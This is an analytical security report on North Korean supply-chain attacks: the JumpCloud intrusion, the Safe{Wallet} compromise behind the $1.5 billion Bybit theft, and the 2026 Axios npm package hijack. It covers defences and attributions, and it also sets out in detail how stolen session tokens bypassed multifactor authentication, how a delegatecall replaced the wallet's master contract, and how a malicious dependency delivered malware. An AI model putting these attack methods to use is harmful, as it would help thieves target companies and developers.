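Duo's *North Korean Attackers Target Cryptocurrency Via JumpCloud Compromise* reports that Mandiant found the attackers looking for keychains, where macOS stores passwords and other secrets, and for information connected with executives and the company's security team. Executives' computers might have shown who could approve payments. Security staff often have wide access to a company's systems, and their files could have helped the attackers avoid detection.

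Attackers could also have used a software company to reach its customers, as happened with 3CX. Mark Golembiewski, who managed incident response at Mandiant, told Cybersecurity Dive there was no evidence of such a cascading compromise.

### The connection from Pyongyang

The attackers normally hid their location by sending their traffic through a chain of relay computers and then a commercial VPN, so a victim's logs would show the VPN's address. Sometimes the attackers failed to use the VPN, and Mandiant noted that VPNs also occasionally fail and reveal the user's real address, as TechTarget reported.

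Mandiant saw UNC4899 connect directly to one of the group's own relays from an IP address in Ryugyong-dong, a district of Pyongyang. It also saw the attackers log in to a Pyongyang IP address from one of the intermediate computers they controlled. Mandiant took the connection to the North Korean network to be a mistake because it was brief.

This is strong evidence that the attackers were North Korean. Someone trying to frame North Korea would have needed access to a computer in Pyongyang, and would probably have left a more obvious trail. The address is much weaker evidence of which North Korean team was responsible. Mandiant attributed the intrusion to UNC4899, probably the same group as TraderTraitor, because the attackers were after credentials and reconnaissance data.

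JumpCloud and CrowdStrike had blamed North Korea four days before Mandiant published the Pyongyang evidence. The security company SentinelOne had independently reached the same conclusion by examining the internet addresses and domains that JumpCloud released. One address was linked to a domain that also appeared in a GitHub warning about hackers who tricked people in the cryptocurrency industry into running malicious npm packages. GitHub attributed that campaign to TraderTraitor.

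SentinelOne could not tell whether the two campaigns were part of one operation or separate efforts by the same attackers. It also warned that another address on JumpCloud's list belonged to a server hosting many unrelated websites, so traffic to it was not suspicious by itself. The attribution to North Korea is convincing mainly because the shared infrastructure and the direct connection both point there.

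### Whether the intrusion led to a theft

No published account traces a cryptocurrency theft to the JumpCloud intrusion. Golembiewski said Mandiant had found no successful theft where it could look, but could not see what had happened to every victim. The Council on Foreign Relations lists the incident as "Financial Theft" in *Targeting of IT company as part of a supply-chain attack* (2023). That label fits the attackers' likely motive but is not evidence that they took any money.

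Austin Larsen, a Mandiant investigator, told Dark Reading that the attackers were mainly collecting credentials and information for future intrusions, and that in at least one case they had gathered credentials from priority targets. This is hard to reconcile with Golembiewski's statement that Mandiant had not observed any data theft, unless he was speaking of a different victim or did not count credentials as data. Stolen passwords can remain useful for months, so a later theft is possible.

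The Record's *North Korean hackers linked to attempted supply-chain attack on JumpCloud customers* called the attack "attempted" because JumpCloud had said only that some customers were "impacted". Mandiant's findings soon showed that the attackers had breached at least one customer.

On 22 July 2023, hackers took $37.3 million from CoinsPaid, a cryptocurrency payment company. This theft is easy to confuse with the JumpCloud intrusion. CoinsPaid says fake recruiters had tried to get its employees to install either the JumpCloud agent or a special program as part of a technical test. If the agent was genuine and connected to an account the recruiters controlled, they could have sent commands to an employee's computer without breaking into JumpCloud.

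CoinsPaid attributes the successful attack to a malicious program that an employee installed as a test for a supposed job at Crypto.com. The attackers then created withdrawal requests that the company's systems accepted as valid, without ever obtaining the private keys. CoinsPaid suspects North Korean hackers, but nothing in its account suggests that access stolen from JumpCloud played a part.

### What a customer could have seen or blocked

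The intrusion left evidence in the JumpCloud agent's log on customers' machines, where Mandiant found the instruction that triggered the script. JumpCloud let administrators retrieve these logs remotely. But the agent routinely runs scripts, so one more would not have looked strange. To spot it, an administrator would have had to compare the log with a list of commands the company had issued.

After the public announcement, some customers tried to check their systems for signs of the intrusion. In *Jumpcloud intrusion detection* (2023), a thread on JumpCloud's forum, one customer described looking for unfamiliar users and commands and reading log entries from 22 June onwards. The malicious commands may not have appeared on the ordinary commands page, because the attackers had inserted them directly into JumpCloud's database.

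JumpCloud now keeps command results for 30 days. If it did the same in 2023, customers also had only about two weeks after learning of the intrusion to check any results from 27 June.

Antivirus software might have caught the malware, but JumpCloud advises customers that they may need to add its agent to their antivirus program's list of trusted software, because some antivirus programs block scheduled commands. Depending on the program, trusting the agent could also make it less likely to stop something the agent downloads. The Macs' built-in protection recorded traces of the attackers' programs, which helped Mandiant identify the programs, but Mandiant found that this part of Apple's system did not appear to be set up to block anything.

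JumpCloud's *July 2023 Incident Indicators of Compromise (IoCs)* (2023) gave customers addresses to block and search for in their logs from 20 June to 5 July. The list came too late to prevent the infections. Some of the domains on it resembled the names of Datadog and Zscaler, whose products many companies use, so a person skimming the logs could easily have missed them. A company that let its computers contact only approved destinations might have stopped the first download, though such rules are hard to maintain on developers' laptops.

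A cryptocurrency firm could have protected itself more dependably by keeping the agent off any computer used to prepare or approve transfers. It would then have had to update and monitor those computers some other way, and make sure that attackers could not reach them with passwords stored on managed laptops.

Customers could do nothing about the weakness inside JumpCloud. After the intrusion, the company reduced developers' default permissions and started replacing static credentials with short-lived ones. It also required more than one person to approve access to data that could affect customers' devices. In September 2023 it was still working on tying all such access to a customer request.

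## How one developer's laptop gave control of Safe{Wallet}'s website

The Bybit theft, like the JumpCloud intrusion, began on one engineer's computer. On 4 February 2025, a developer at Safe{Wallet} ran a program that let North Korean hackers into the developer's Mac laptop. By the next morning the hackers were in Safe's account at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers and storage over the internet. Two weeks later they replaced a file on the website where Safe's customers review and approve transfers. On 21 February the altered page misled Bybit's staff into approving the theft.

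### The stock simulator

On 2 February, the attackers registered an internet domain with a name that suggested stock prices, according to Netlas' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack & How OSINT Led to Its Attribution* (2025). Two days later, the developer's laptop contacted that domain from a Docker project whose name described it as a stock investment simulator. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run, and developers often use it to try out other people's work.

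The project was gone by the time investigators examined the laptop, but some of its files remained in the Downloads folder. That suggests someone persuaded the developer to download it, though no public account identifies the person or the pretext. In September 2024 the same group had used Telegram to ask a developer at a cryptocurrency exchange for help with a faulty Docker project, which installed a backdoor called PLOTTWIST. It is unclear whether the attackers approached Safe's developer the same way, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025).

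The simulator may have taken over the laptop through a known weakness in PyYAML, a library for reading configuration files. Netlas states this as fact, but the evidence is indirect. For *Bit ByBit*, the security software company Elastic rebuilt the attack in a laboratory using samples that Unit 42 had collected elsewhere. Elastic thought the program at Safe resembled those samples but could not tell whether it installed the same malware.

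Docker may also have helped the attackers avoid notice. Elastic points out that Apple's security framework cannot monitor what happens inside a Docker container, the enclosed space where the packaged program runs. Monitoring software detects only Docker opening files such as AWS credentials. Developers trust Docker, and their tools open such files all the time.

### How the attackers got past multifactor authentication

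Safe required its developers to repeat multifactor authentication every 12 hours to keep working in AWS, according to CryptoSlate's *Safe's internal investigation reveals developer's laptop breach led to Bybit hack*. After such a login, AWS issues a temporary credential made up of a key identifier, a secret key and a session token. Malware on the laptop can copy all three, and AWS accepts them from any computer until they expire, without requiring multifactor authentication again.

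The attackers first used the developer's access at 08:36 UTC on 5 February, almost 24 hours after infecting the laptop. If Safe's 12-hour limit on tokens worked as described, any token on the laptop when it was infected would have expired the previous evening, so the attackers must have stolen a new one after the developer logged in again. The limit would have been good protection against a one-time theft, but it did much less against malware that stayed on the laptop and could steal a new token after each login.

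At 14:06 the same day, they tried to register their own authentication device on the developer's AWS user account. This might have let them log in whenever they liked, but the attempt failed. AWS (2023) had described a narrow set of conditions in which someone with only a user's long-term keys could add a device and gain all the access the user had after multifactor authentication. Nothing suggests that Safe's account met those conditions.

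Elastic attributes the failure to an AWS rule that stops temporary sessions from changing user accounts unless they carry proof of multifactor authentication. This explanation is incomplete, because Elastic also describes the developer's tokens as secured by multifactor authentication. The attempt may have failed because Safe did not allow its developers to add devices.

Several accounts reverse the order of these events. Rekt's *Not So Safe* says the attackers turned to the stolen tokens only after failing to register a device, and CryptoSlate gives much the same account. heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* also puts the failure first, but describes it as several attempts to create an AWS account, which is probably a garbled version of the same event.

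Netlas gives exact times, apparently from Safe's own report, that place the first use of stolen tokens five and a half hours before the failed attempt to register a device. Elastic gives the same order, which also makes more sense because the attackers needed access to the developer's account before they could try to add a device to it. The other sources may be describing what happened next, when the attackers had to keep taking tokens from the laptop because they had no device of their own.

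### Two weeks in Safe's AWS account

Relying on the developer's tokens limited when the attackers could work. According to Safe's statement, quoted by The Hacker News, they matched their activity to the developer's schedule. This also made them harder to notice, since requests at three in the morning might have looked strange.

The attackers' requests were also unusual because they came from ExpressVPN, a commercial VPN. The software sending them identified itself as running on Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testers, even though the developer's laptop was a Mac. Investigators found these details in the records afterwards, but published accounts do not mention any alert at the time.

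Elastic thinks the attackers probably listed the account's storage areas and user permissions before they changed the website, but it notes that their exact actions between 5 and 17 February remain undisclosed. At 03:22 UTC on 17 February, something inside Safe's AWS environment was communicating with a server the attackers controlled. Mandiant found three more domains in AWS network records and the laptop's logs and linked them to the group, according to CryptoSlate.

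### The replaced file

Safe kept the finished files of its website in S3, an AWS storage service. They included the JavaScript that runs in visitors' browsers, so anyone who could overwrite a file in S3 could change the code every visitor ran. The site's address would still be correct and the connection secure, because the altered file would come from Safe's own storage.

The attackers replaced a JavaScript file at 15:29:25 UTC on 19 February, according to findings quoted in *Bybit Forensic Investigation Determines $1,480,000,000 Hack Stemmed From Vulnerability in Safe Wallet* (Richardson, 2025). SlowMist, a blockchain security company, compared copies of the site saved over several months and found that only one file had changed. Public web archives saved that file twice on 19 February, and Netlas reports that the first copy was clean and the second malicious.

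The altered file was on the site for just under 47 hours, not the four days that Ledger Insights and Netlas mention. Ledger Insights and heise online date the change to 17 February, but the clean copy from 19 February is strong evidence against that date. The confusion may come from the suspicious traffic that investigators found in AWS on 17 February.

The malicious code checked which wallet was in use before acting, so other customers who opened the site during those hours could have loaded it without any effect. Finance Magnates reports that it acted only for Bybit's wallet contract and one other address, which investigators had not identified. Elastic says the attackers controlled the second address, in which case they may have used it to test the code. When the code detected Bybit's wallet, it changed the transaction sent for signature while the page continued to show the original.

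Safe's other customers avoided theft only because the attackers did not target them. SlowMist founder Yu Xian said that anyone using Safe's multisignature service could in theory be exploited, according to CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability*.

The fraudulent Bybit transaction went through at 14:13:35 UTC on 21 February. The attackers uploaded clean JavaScript at 14:15:13 and again at 14:15:32. By Netlas's timeline, the first upload came almost a minute before they moved about 400,000 ether out of the wallet. They no longer needed the malicious code because the fraudulent transaction had already given them control of the wallet.

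### What each investigation found

Bybit hired Sygnia and Verichains, and its chief executive, Ben Zhou, published their interim findings on 26 February. Safe hired Mandiant and published its preliminary report with the firm on 6 March.

| Investigator | Hired by | Main evidence | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Bybit | Browser files, S3 upload times, web archives | The malicious code came from Safe's S3 storage, and Bybit's own systems showed no sign of intrusion |
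| Verichains | Bybit | Archived copies of Safe's website | Someone had replaced a harmless file with code aimed at Bybit |
| Mandiant | Safe | The developer's laptop, AWS records | The attackers came in through the laptop and stolen session tokens, and belonged to UNC4899 |

The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reported that Sygnia found the altered script stored in the signers' browsers. This connects the file on Safe's website to the computers that approved the theft. Investigators on Bybit's side could not see how the file had got onto the website. CoinGape reports that Sygnia and Verichains thought the attackers had probably compromised Safe's account for S3 or for CloudFront, the AWS service that delivers stored files to visitors. Mandiant, working inside Safe, could trace the attack back to the laptop.

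Bybit had an interest in blaming its supplier, but Safe agreed that the attack came through its own developer, which is convincing because Safe had reason to deny it. Safe's agreement does not settle whether Bybit should have caught the fraudulent transaction anyway.

Mandiant identified the group partly by its habits. Mandiant had seen UNC4899 use stock-themed Docker projects before and, according to heise online, had often seen the group combine ExpressVPN with Kali Linux. Anyone can use those two tools, so they are weak evidence by themselves. A domain almost identical to the one the laptop contacted provides a closer link. The attackers had registered it on 7 January through the same company, and SlowMist had already connected it with North Korea.

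The attackers removed their malware from the laptop and cleared its Bash history, a record of commands typed into the computer. Andersen reports in *Safe Wallet releases update on $1.5b Bybit hack, lists new security enhancements* that this made it harder to establish what they had done after getting into the machine. Investigators had more success with evidence the attackers could not easily reach, such as archived web pages and files in Bybit's browsers.

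The Safe Ecosystem Foundation, which promotes Safe's technology but does not run the wallet service, said the Safe{Wallet} team would publish a full post-mortem after the investigation. In August 2025 Netlas was still citing the preliminary report. Elastic also says it is unknown what exact permissions the developer had, how the laptop stored the tokens, and how Safe normally put new versions of its site online.

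### Why one person could change the site

Safe described the developer as "one of the very few personnel that had higher access" and said the job required this access. Published accounts do not explain what the job was, or why it required access that let someone overwrite files on the live website. According to heise online, Safe's chief product officer, Rahul Rumalla, would not say whether the laptop was a work computer or whether the developer's role was publicly known, because he wanted to protect the employee's privacy.

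Safe had rules that should have made a change like this difficult. CryptoSlate reports that Safe limited privileged access to a few developers, separated source code from infrastructure management, and required several colleagues to review changes before they went live. When someone on X asked how the attackers had inserted their code despite these reviews, Rumalla replied only that the attackers had manoeuvred cleverly around the precautions.

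Distrust's *The Safe{Wallet}/Bybit incident report and mitigation strategies* quotes Sygnia as saying that the attackers modified the JavaScript directly in S3. Code review normally covers changes that programmers submit to the source code. The attackers overwrote the finished file, so Safe's reviewers had no submission to examine.

This also limits what customers could learn from the foundation's statement that outside researchers had found no vulnerability in Safe's smart contracts or source code. The statement may be correct, but customers' browsers were running the file in S3, which no longer matched the source code.

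Safe's normal release process may also have been weak. Khan (2025), in *(Not So) Safe{Wallet}*, examined Safe's GitHub setup shortly after the theft and concluded that any Safe developer could have used it to put a backdoor in the public website. An attacker would have needed a developer's GitHub login to do the same. Khan knew of no evidence that the Bybit attackers had used this route, but the finding casts doubt on how much protection Safe's peer reviews provided.

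Safe evidently had no effective check that the live files matched the version its staff had approved. An automatic comparison could have exposed the altered file long before Bybit's transfer two days later. Requiring a second person to approve any direct change to the storage might have prevented the alteration, because control of one laptop would not have been enough to make it.

Distrust, a security consultancy that drew up a design for Safe, proposes that one engineer deploy new code and a second independently verify that it matches the source. The firm argues that tighter permissions alone tend to move the risk to another administrator, because most companies have someone who can change everything. Distrust also objects to calling a wallet cold if using it depends on an online service.

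### What Safe changed

The Safe{Wallet} team rebuilt and reconfigured all its infrastructure, replaced all its credentials, and then restored the service in stages. The new credentials would have shut out anyone still holding the old ones. The team said these changes ensured "the attack vector is fully eliminated", although it was still investigating and had not yet published a detailed account of how the attackers got in.

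The March report described further measures. According to heise online, Safe temporarily blocked outside services from its transaction system and introduced monitoring at every level of its technology. CoinGape's *Safe Confirms Full Infrastructure Reset After February Bybit Hack* also lists real-time threat detection, restrictions on hardware wallets and third-party transaction checks. Monitoring might have detected the unfamiliar computer using the developer's account. A third-party check could help even if someone altered the website again, provided it examined the transaction independently of the page.

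Neither article mentions a rule requiring two people to approve changes to the live files, though their lists may be incomplete. Without such a rule, another compromised laptop could again give an attacker control of the website.

Safe also published guidance for customers on checking what they sign and promised to lead an industry effort to make transactions easier to verify. It called signing the last line of defence and said this defence works only if users understand what they are signing.

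## How Bybit's signers approved the theft

Bybit kept the ether in a multisignature wallet that needed three approvals for each transfer. On 21 February 2025, three of its executives approved what they thought was a routine transfer from this cold wallet to a warm one. Safe's website, which the attackers had altered two days earlier, showed them that transfer but sent a different instruction to their signing devices. The attackers didn't need to steal a private key, because the executives' signatures gave control of the wallet to a program the attackers had written. Most of the money was gone within three minutes.

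### What the page showed and what it sent

Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, was the last of the three signers to approve the transfer. *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times article reprinted by Oman Observer, reports that he received a link through Safe inviting him to approve it. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* summarises a livestream two hours after the theft, in which Zhou said that the page had shown the correct destination and that the web address was Safe's.

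Owners of a Safe wallet each sign a message that lists a transaction's details. Safe's servers hold the message and pass it from one owner to the next until enough have signed. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, examined the altered file to work out how the attackers interfered with this process. When a Bybit signer went to approve a transfer, the attackers' code saved a copy of the original message, changed several details, and sent the changed version to the signing device. After the signer approved it, the code restored the original details, attached the new signature to them, and sent both to Safe's servers. The next signer therefore also saw the intended transfer.

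| Detail | A routine ether transfer | What the signers approved |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Bybit's own wallet | A contract the attackers had written |
| Amount of ether | The sum to be moved | Zero |
| Attached instruction | None | A function named "transfer", with the address of the attackers' second contract |
| Type of operation | 0, an ordinary call | 1, a delegatecall |

A signature is valid only for the exact message the owner signed, so the signatures on Safe's servers did not match the transfer displayed beside them. Rivas and colleagues infer that the servers accepted them anyway. Safe added a check after the theft, and Rivas and colleagues confirmed that its servers now reject mismatched signatures.

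### How the approved instruction took over the wallet

An instruction to send zero ether could empty the wallet because of the last row in the table. Bybit's wallet consisted of two smart contracts, a proxy and a master copy. The proxy held the money but contained almost no rules. Its first storage position, slot 0, held the address of the master copy, and the proxy ran whatever code was at that address. The master copy contained the rules, including the requirement for three signatures.

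In an ordinary call, one contract asks another to run its code on its own data. In a delegatecall, the first contract borrows the other's code and runs it on the first contract's data. Borrowed code can therefore change anything the wallet stores, including slot 0. The theft used this in five steps:

1. The attackers submitted the altered message and the three signatures to the proxy, which ran the master copy's code.
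2. The master copy checked the signatures and accepted them, because the owners had signed exactly this message.
3. It borrowed the code of the attackers' first contract and ran the function named "transfer".
4. That function transferred nothing. It wrote the address of the attackers' second contract into slot 0.
5. From then on, the proxy ran the second contract's code, which let the attackers withdraw funds without the owners' signatures.

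Programmers can give a function any name. CertiK points out that the instruction would have looked like a simple token transfer to anyone who decoded it, whereas a function named "upgrade" might have worried them.

CertiK also reports that the attackers had placed both contracts on Ethereum on 18 February, the day before they altered Safe's website. Cyfrin, a blockchain security company, reports that their first withdrawal was worth only $90, and considers such small payments characteristic of North Korean thefts. The withdrawal was probably a test. Less than three minutes after gaining control of the wallet, they took 401,346 ether, worth about $1.1 billion. They also took 90,375 stETH, worth about $250 million, and smaller amounts of mETH and cmETH. All three are tokens that represent ether their owners have deposited to earn a return.

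Zhou found out half an hour after he signed, when Bybit's chief financial officer telephoned him.

### What the signing devices displayed

Bybit's signing devices, made by the French company Ledger, received the altered message, so they were the one place where the executives could have seen that something was wrong. Four Pillars, a cryptocurrency research firm, reports that Zhou saw only "a lot of code" on his device instead of a clear destination. According to CertiK's summary of the livestream, he said he did not verify the transaction on the device before signing. Both accounts can be true, since he could hardly have verified a transaction he could not read.

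Bybit's signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device, a practice known as blind signing. Fierman, of the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis, gives the same account in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*.

The signers might have had a better chance of noticing the change on a different device that supported EIP-712, an Ethereum standard that presents a message as labelled fields. Rivas and colleagues displayed an example on one such device, a Trezor, and compared the genuine and altered requests in MetaMask, a browser wallet. The altered request had a different destination, and its operation type was 1 instead of 0. But the attached instruction still appeared as a string of characters, because the standard does not decode nested instructions. The researchers thought a signer could easily mistake one request for the other.

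Labelled fields can also overwhelm signers. *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, includes a picture of a device prompting its user to verify the 54th field of a Safe transaction, with more to come. The proposal argues that nobody will realistically check them all.

A signer who noticed the delegatecall might still have approved it. Rivas and colleagues found that Bybit had made a similar one on 14 January to move mETH tokens. The unfamiliar destination would probably have been the clearest warning, but only to a signer who knew the warm wallet's address and whose device displayed the destination.

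### Why three signatures were not three checks

Extra signers protect against deception only if they use different ways to check what they are approving. All three signers at Bybit relied on Safe's website. The Block reported that Sygnia found the altered code on every computer Bybit used to create and sign the transaction.

Suppose each of the three signers misses a fraudulent transaction one time in ten. If they check independently, all three will miss it only one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If they only read the same false page, the second and third signers add almost no protection, because none of them sees a reason to object.

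Four Pillars suggests that signers use different interfaces. At Bybit, this could have stopped the theft even if nobody had noticed the tampering. If one executive had used a clean copy of Safe's software, they would have signed the original transfer. That signature would not have been valid for the altered message, so the attackers would have had only two of the three signatures they needed.

### Checks that could have exposed the change

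Before an owner signs, the software reduces the message to a hash. For a Safe wallet, the calculation is

*H* = keccak256(0x1901 ‖ *D* ‖ *M*)

Here keccak256 is Ethereum's hash function, 0x1901 is a fixed prefix, and ‖ joins the parts end to end. *D* is a hash that identifies the wallet, and *M* is a hash of the transaction's details, including its destination, amount, attached instruction and operation type. Changing only the operation type from 0 to 1 produces a completely different *M*, and therefore a different *H*.

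Many signing devices show hashes of a transaction when they cannot show its details. A Bybit employee could have entered the intended transfer into a program on a separate computer, calculated its hashes and compared them with those on the device. The two sets would not have matched. The separate computer is important because someone who controls a web page can change any hash it displays.

People often make a similar-looking check that would not have worked. *What Blind Signing Actually Means* (Marc, 2026) describes careful users who copy the instruction from Safe's page into another program, which decodes it and confirms what the page showed. These users are still signing blind, because they have not compared the instruction with what the device received.

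Simulation has the same limitation. A simulator runs a transaction on a copy of the blockchain and shows the result before anyone signs. Wilson Center suggests that this would have let Bybit's employees preview where the money was going, and it would have if they had simulated the message on their devices. The result would have shown no ether leaving the wallet and a new address in slot 0, which would make no sense for a routine transfer. But simulating the transfer shown on the page would have produced the result they expected.

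Downloading the pending transaction from Safe's servers would probably not have helped either, because the attackers' code had restored the original details there. But the first executive's signature did not match those details, so a program that compared them could have warned Bybit before the second executive signed.

These checks are tedious to do by hand. Signers have to compare a 64-character hash for every transfer, and nearly all transfers are genuine. Executives approving a familiar transfer late in the evening are also likely to be less suspicious. Safe introduced Safe Utils, a tool for verifying hashes independently, only after the theft.

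Automatic rules would have been more reliable than human review. Rivas and colleagues suggest a service inside Bybit that checks each transaction against the company's policies. Anyone can submit a fully signed Safe transaction to Ethereum, as the attackers did, so the service would need to block a bad transaction before the last signature left Bybit. The researchers also argue that Bybit should have used a simpler contract that allowed only the transfers it needed and had no general delegatecall function. The attackers could not then have used the same method, even if they had deceived every signer.

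The Wilson Center also recommends delaying large withdrawals. A delay based on the amount would not have caught the fraudulent transaction, because it sent zero ether. The attackers' contract would not have enforced Bybit's rules on the withdrawals that followed. The delay would also have needed to cover changes to the wallet's controlling contract.

### Three similar thefts in 2024

Bybit was not the first company whose staff approved one transaction while believing it was another.

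DMM Bitcoin's loss through its wallet provider, Ginco, is the clearest case of a compromised supplier. The wallet executed a different transfer from the one the exchange had requested. MSMT does not explain what DMM Bitcoin's staff saw on their screens or whether they could have noticed the change.

The WazirX theft is much less clear. CoinDesk's *WazirX, Liminal Custody Blame Each Other* (2024) reports that WazirX blamed a discrepancy between what Liminal's interface displayed and what the transaction contained. Liminal replied that nobody had breached its infrastructure and that three of WazirX's machines had inserted the malicious instructions. MSMT reported a lack of evidence that WazirX's signing devices were compromised, which weakens Liminal's explanation but does not show that the attackers were inside Liminal. Liminal also had to sign the transaction, so if the signers did approve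 a disguised change to the contract, Liminal's own check failed too.

At Radiant Capital, the attackers compromised the victim rather than a supplier. CertiK reports that malware on several developers' computers made Safe's interface display legitimate transactions while sending malicious ones to the hardware wallets. The developers found nothing wrong when they reviewed the transactions on screen and simulated them with a tool called Tenderly. The simulations presumably used the same false details as the screens. Bybit's signers might have been better off in one respect, because the altered code was in a web page and other programs on their computers could still be trusted.

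| Victim | Loss | Where the displayed and signed transactions diverged | Was a supplier compromised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMM Bitcoin, May 2024 | $308 million | In requests passing through Ginco | Yes, Ginco |
| WazirX, July 2024 | $230 million | Between Liminal's interface and the signed transaction, according to WazirX | Disputed |
| Radiant Capital, October 2024 | $50 million | On the developers' own computers | No |
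| Bybit, February 2025 | $1.5 billion | In the web page that Safe supplied | Yes, Safe |

The attribution to North Korea is strongest for Bybit and DMM Bitcoin. The FBI named TraderTraitor five days after the Bybit theft, in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). In January 2025 the United States, Japan and South Korea jointly blamed North Korea for the DMM Bitcoin theft. The American and South Korean governments also blamed it for the WazirX and Radiant thefts, but said they were relying on industry analysis. Elliptic, a blockchain analysis company, had pointed to North Korean hackers within a day of the WazirX theft.

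### Whether Bybit or Safe was responsible

Bybit's best argument is that its staff used the right website, checked the address and saw the right destination. They could not have told from the page that Safe's own storage was supplying altered code. Bybit (2025) emphasised that its own systems were intact and said the attackers had been able to "totally deceive signers".

Several security specialists also criticised Safe. Mudit Gupta, chief information security officer at Polygon Labs, questioned why one developer could change the live website and why nobody was monitoring the files, according to CryptoSlate. Yu Xian of SlowMist said subresource integrity, a basic browser feature, would have prevented the attack. With this feature, the page lists the expected hash of each script, and the browser refuses to run a script that does not match. Rivas and colleagues agree that such a check would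 have worked, but only if the attackers could not also change the page that listed the hashes.

Safe weakened its position on the night of the theft by saying that it had not been hacked. Khan notes that this turned out to be false.

The best argument for Safe is that its contracts did what three of the wallet's owners had signed. In its statement, the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) did not accuse Bybit, though it told users to be extremely careful when signing. A person familiar with the matter was more direct, saying the theft would have been impossible if Bybit had not signed blind, according to CoinDesk's *Bybit and Safe Custody Are at Odds on Who’s to Blame*.

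Hasu, strategy lead at the Ethereum research company Flashbots, argued that firms should always assume a website is compromised, and that a company whose signing process doesn't allow for this is ultimately at fault. He saw no excuse for moving over $1 billion without verifying the message on a second, offline machine. ChainCatcher's *Hasu defends Safe amidst controversy* identifies him as an investor in Safe and reports that the founder of the trading firm Wintermute accused him of distorting the facts. His investment is a good reason to be cautious about how he assigns blame, but Zhou's own account supports his point about verification.

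Charles Guillemet, an executive at Ledger, told the New York Times that Safe's free product was better suited to hobbyists than to exchanges holding billions. He too has an interest, since Ledger sells a competing system to companies. Ledger also made the devices whose screens Zhou could not interpret.

Safe was responsible for the false page, but Bybit was also at fault for letting so much money depend on it. Both companies had some warning. Seven months earlier, WazirX had publicly described a mismatch between what its signers saw and what they signed, and four months before the Bybit theft, the attackers had deceived Radiant's signers through Safe's interface. Safe could have made its customers' approvals easier to verify before the theft, but did so only afterward.

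Zhou seems to accept part of this. "I should have paid more attention on this area," he told the New York Times, and according to heise online's *Biggest theft in history*, he said Bybit should have moved from Safe to a better system. The company's official position has changed less. In June 2025, Bybit's *The Billion-Dollar Heist and What It Means for Crypto Security* still attributed the theft to a compromised external service.

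Bybit covered the loss with its reserves and loans, including 40,000 ether from a competitor, Bitget. In August 2026, Bybit (2026) announced a lawsuit over the theft against North Korea, its intelligence agency and the Lazarus Group. It did not name Safe as a defendant. By then Bybit had recovered about $48.4 million, and exchanges and custodians had frozen another $30.5 million, for a combined total of about 5% of what the attackers took.

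## How package maintainers became the entry point

The code that attackers put on Safe's website acted only on Bybit's wallet. Thirteen months later, on 31 March 2026, another North Korean group published two malicious versions of Axios, a free package that programs use to send and receive data over the web. The group had taken over the lead maintainer's account. The two versions ran malware on any computer that installed them and stayed available for about three hours.

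A maintainer may own no cryptocurrency and have no security staff, but thousands of companies run whatever they publish. AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* cites the XZ Utils backdoor of 2024, in which an attacker patiently exploited the trust and limited time of volunteer maintainers. North Korean groups have since targeted maintainers' accounts and ordinary developers' computers on a much larger scale.

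### How one update reaches thousands of companies

Programmers choose only some of the packages they use, because each package can depend on others, which can have their own dependencies. Huntress' *axios npm Compromise* describes chains five or six layers deep. A company can therefore install Axios even if none of its programmers chose it. During the attack, Huntress found the malware inside a WordPress development tool on one computer. Another computer seemed to have received it through a package connected with Datadog, a monitoring service, and others through OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents.

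Projects often accept a range of package versions instead of naming one. The entry "^1.14.0", for example, means version 1.14.0 or any later version whose number begins with 1. Axios 1.14.1, which the attackers released, fell within that range, so npm could install it the next time someone set up the project, without anyone approving the change. The attackers also released version 0.30.4 for projects that still used the older series. Many projects keep a lock file, which records the exact versions last installed, and those that installed strictly from it would have stayed on the old version.

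The malicious Axios versions differed from the real ones by a single added dependency, plain-crypto-js. Axios's own code never used it. The dependency was there only so that npm would run its installation script, which downloaded a backdoor even if a company installing Axios never started the program it was building.

Software companies use automated jobs to build and test their programs, sometimes after every change, and each job may download its packages afresh. The jobs need passwords and tokens to fetch private code, reach cloud accounts and publish the results, so malware that runs for a few minutes during a build can steal valuable secrets. Huntress noticed that the Linux version of the Axios malware, unlike the Windows version, did not set itself up to run again after a restart. It suggests that the attackers expected to land on temporary build machines, where they would want only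 the credentials.

Estimates of Axios's downloads range from 70 million to more than 100 million a week. At 100 million, npm serves about 1.8 million copies in an average three hours. That is a rough upper limit on the number of malicious downloads, and the true figure must be lower because many projects would still have requested an older version.

### The approach to Axios's maintainer

Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer, later described how the attackers deceived him. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces parts of his account.

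About two weeks before the release, the attackers contacted Saayman, posing as the founder of a real company. They had copied the founder's likeness and the company's branding. They invited Saayman to a Slack workspace with channels containing what looked like the company's LinkedIn posts. The workspace also had profiles, which Saayman presumes were fake, for the company's staff and several other open-source maintainers.

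The attackers then arranged a Microsoft Teams meeting that several people seemed to be attending. During the meeting, Saayman saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item because he assumed it had to do with Teams, and it gave the attackers remote control of his computer.

Saayman pointed out that Google had already described this method in an article about how UNC1069, the group it blames for the Axios compromise, targets the cryptocurrency industry. The group was now using the same deception on a package maintainer because of the software he could publish.

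Saayman had two-factor authentication "on practically everything", but Huntress reports that the attackers published with a long-lived access token, which npm accepts without a second factor. As with the session tokens at Safe, malware on one computer let the attackers bypass a login that would have been hard to attack directly.

Axios had partly adopted a safer method called trusted publishing, in which a project's automated build proves its identity to npm each time and receives a short-lived credential, so nobody needs to store a permanent one. Axios had set up this method for its main series of releases but had left the old token in place. Its build process supplied both credentials, and npm uses the token when it receives both. The attackers bypassed the build process and published straight from the command line.

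### Three hours online

The attackers published a harmless version of plain-crypto-js, the package they later added, about 18 hours before the attack so that automated scanners would be less likely to treat it as suspiciously new.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March, 05:57 | The attackers publish a harmless version of plain-crypto-js |
| 30 March, 23:59 | They publish a malicious version |
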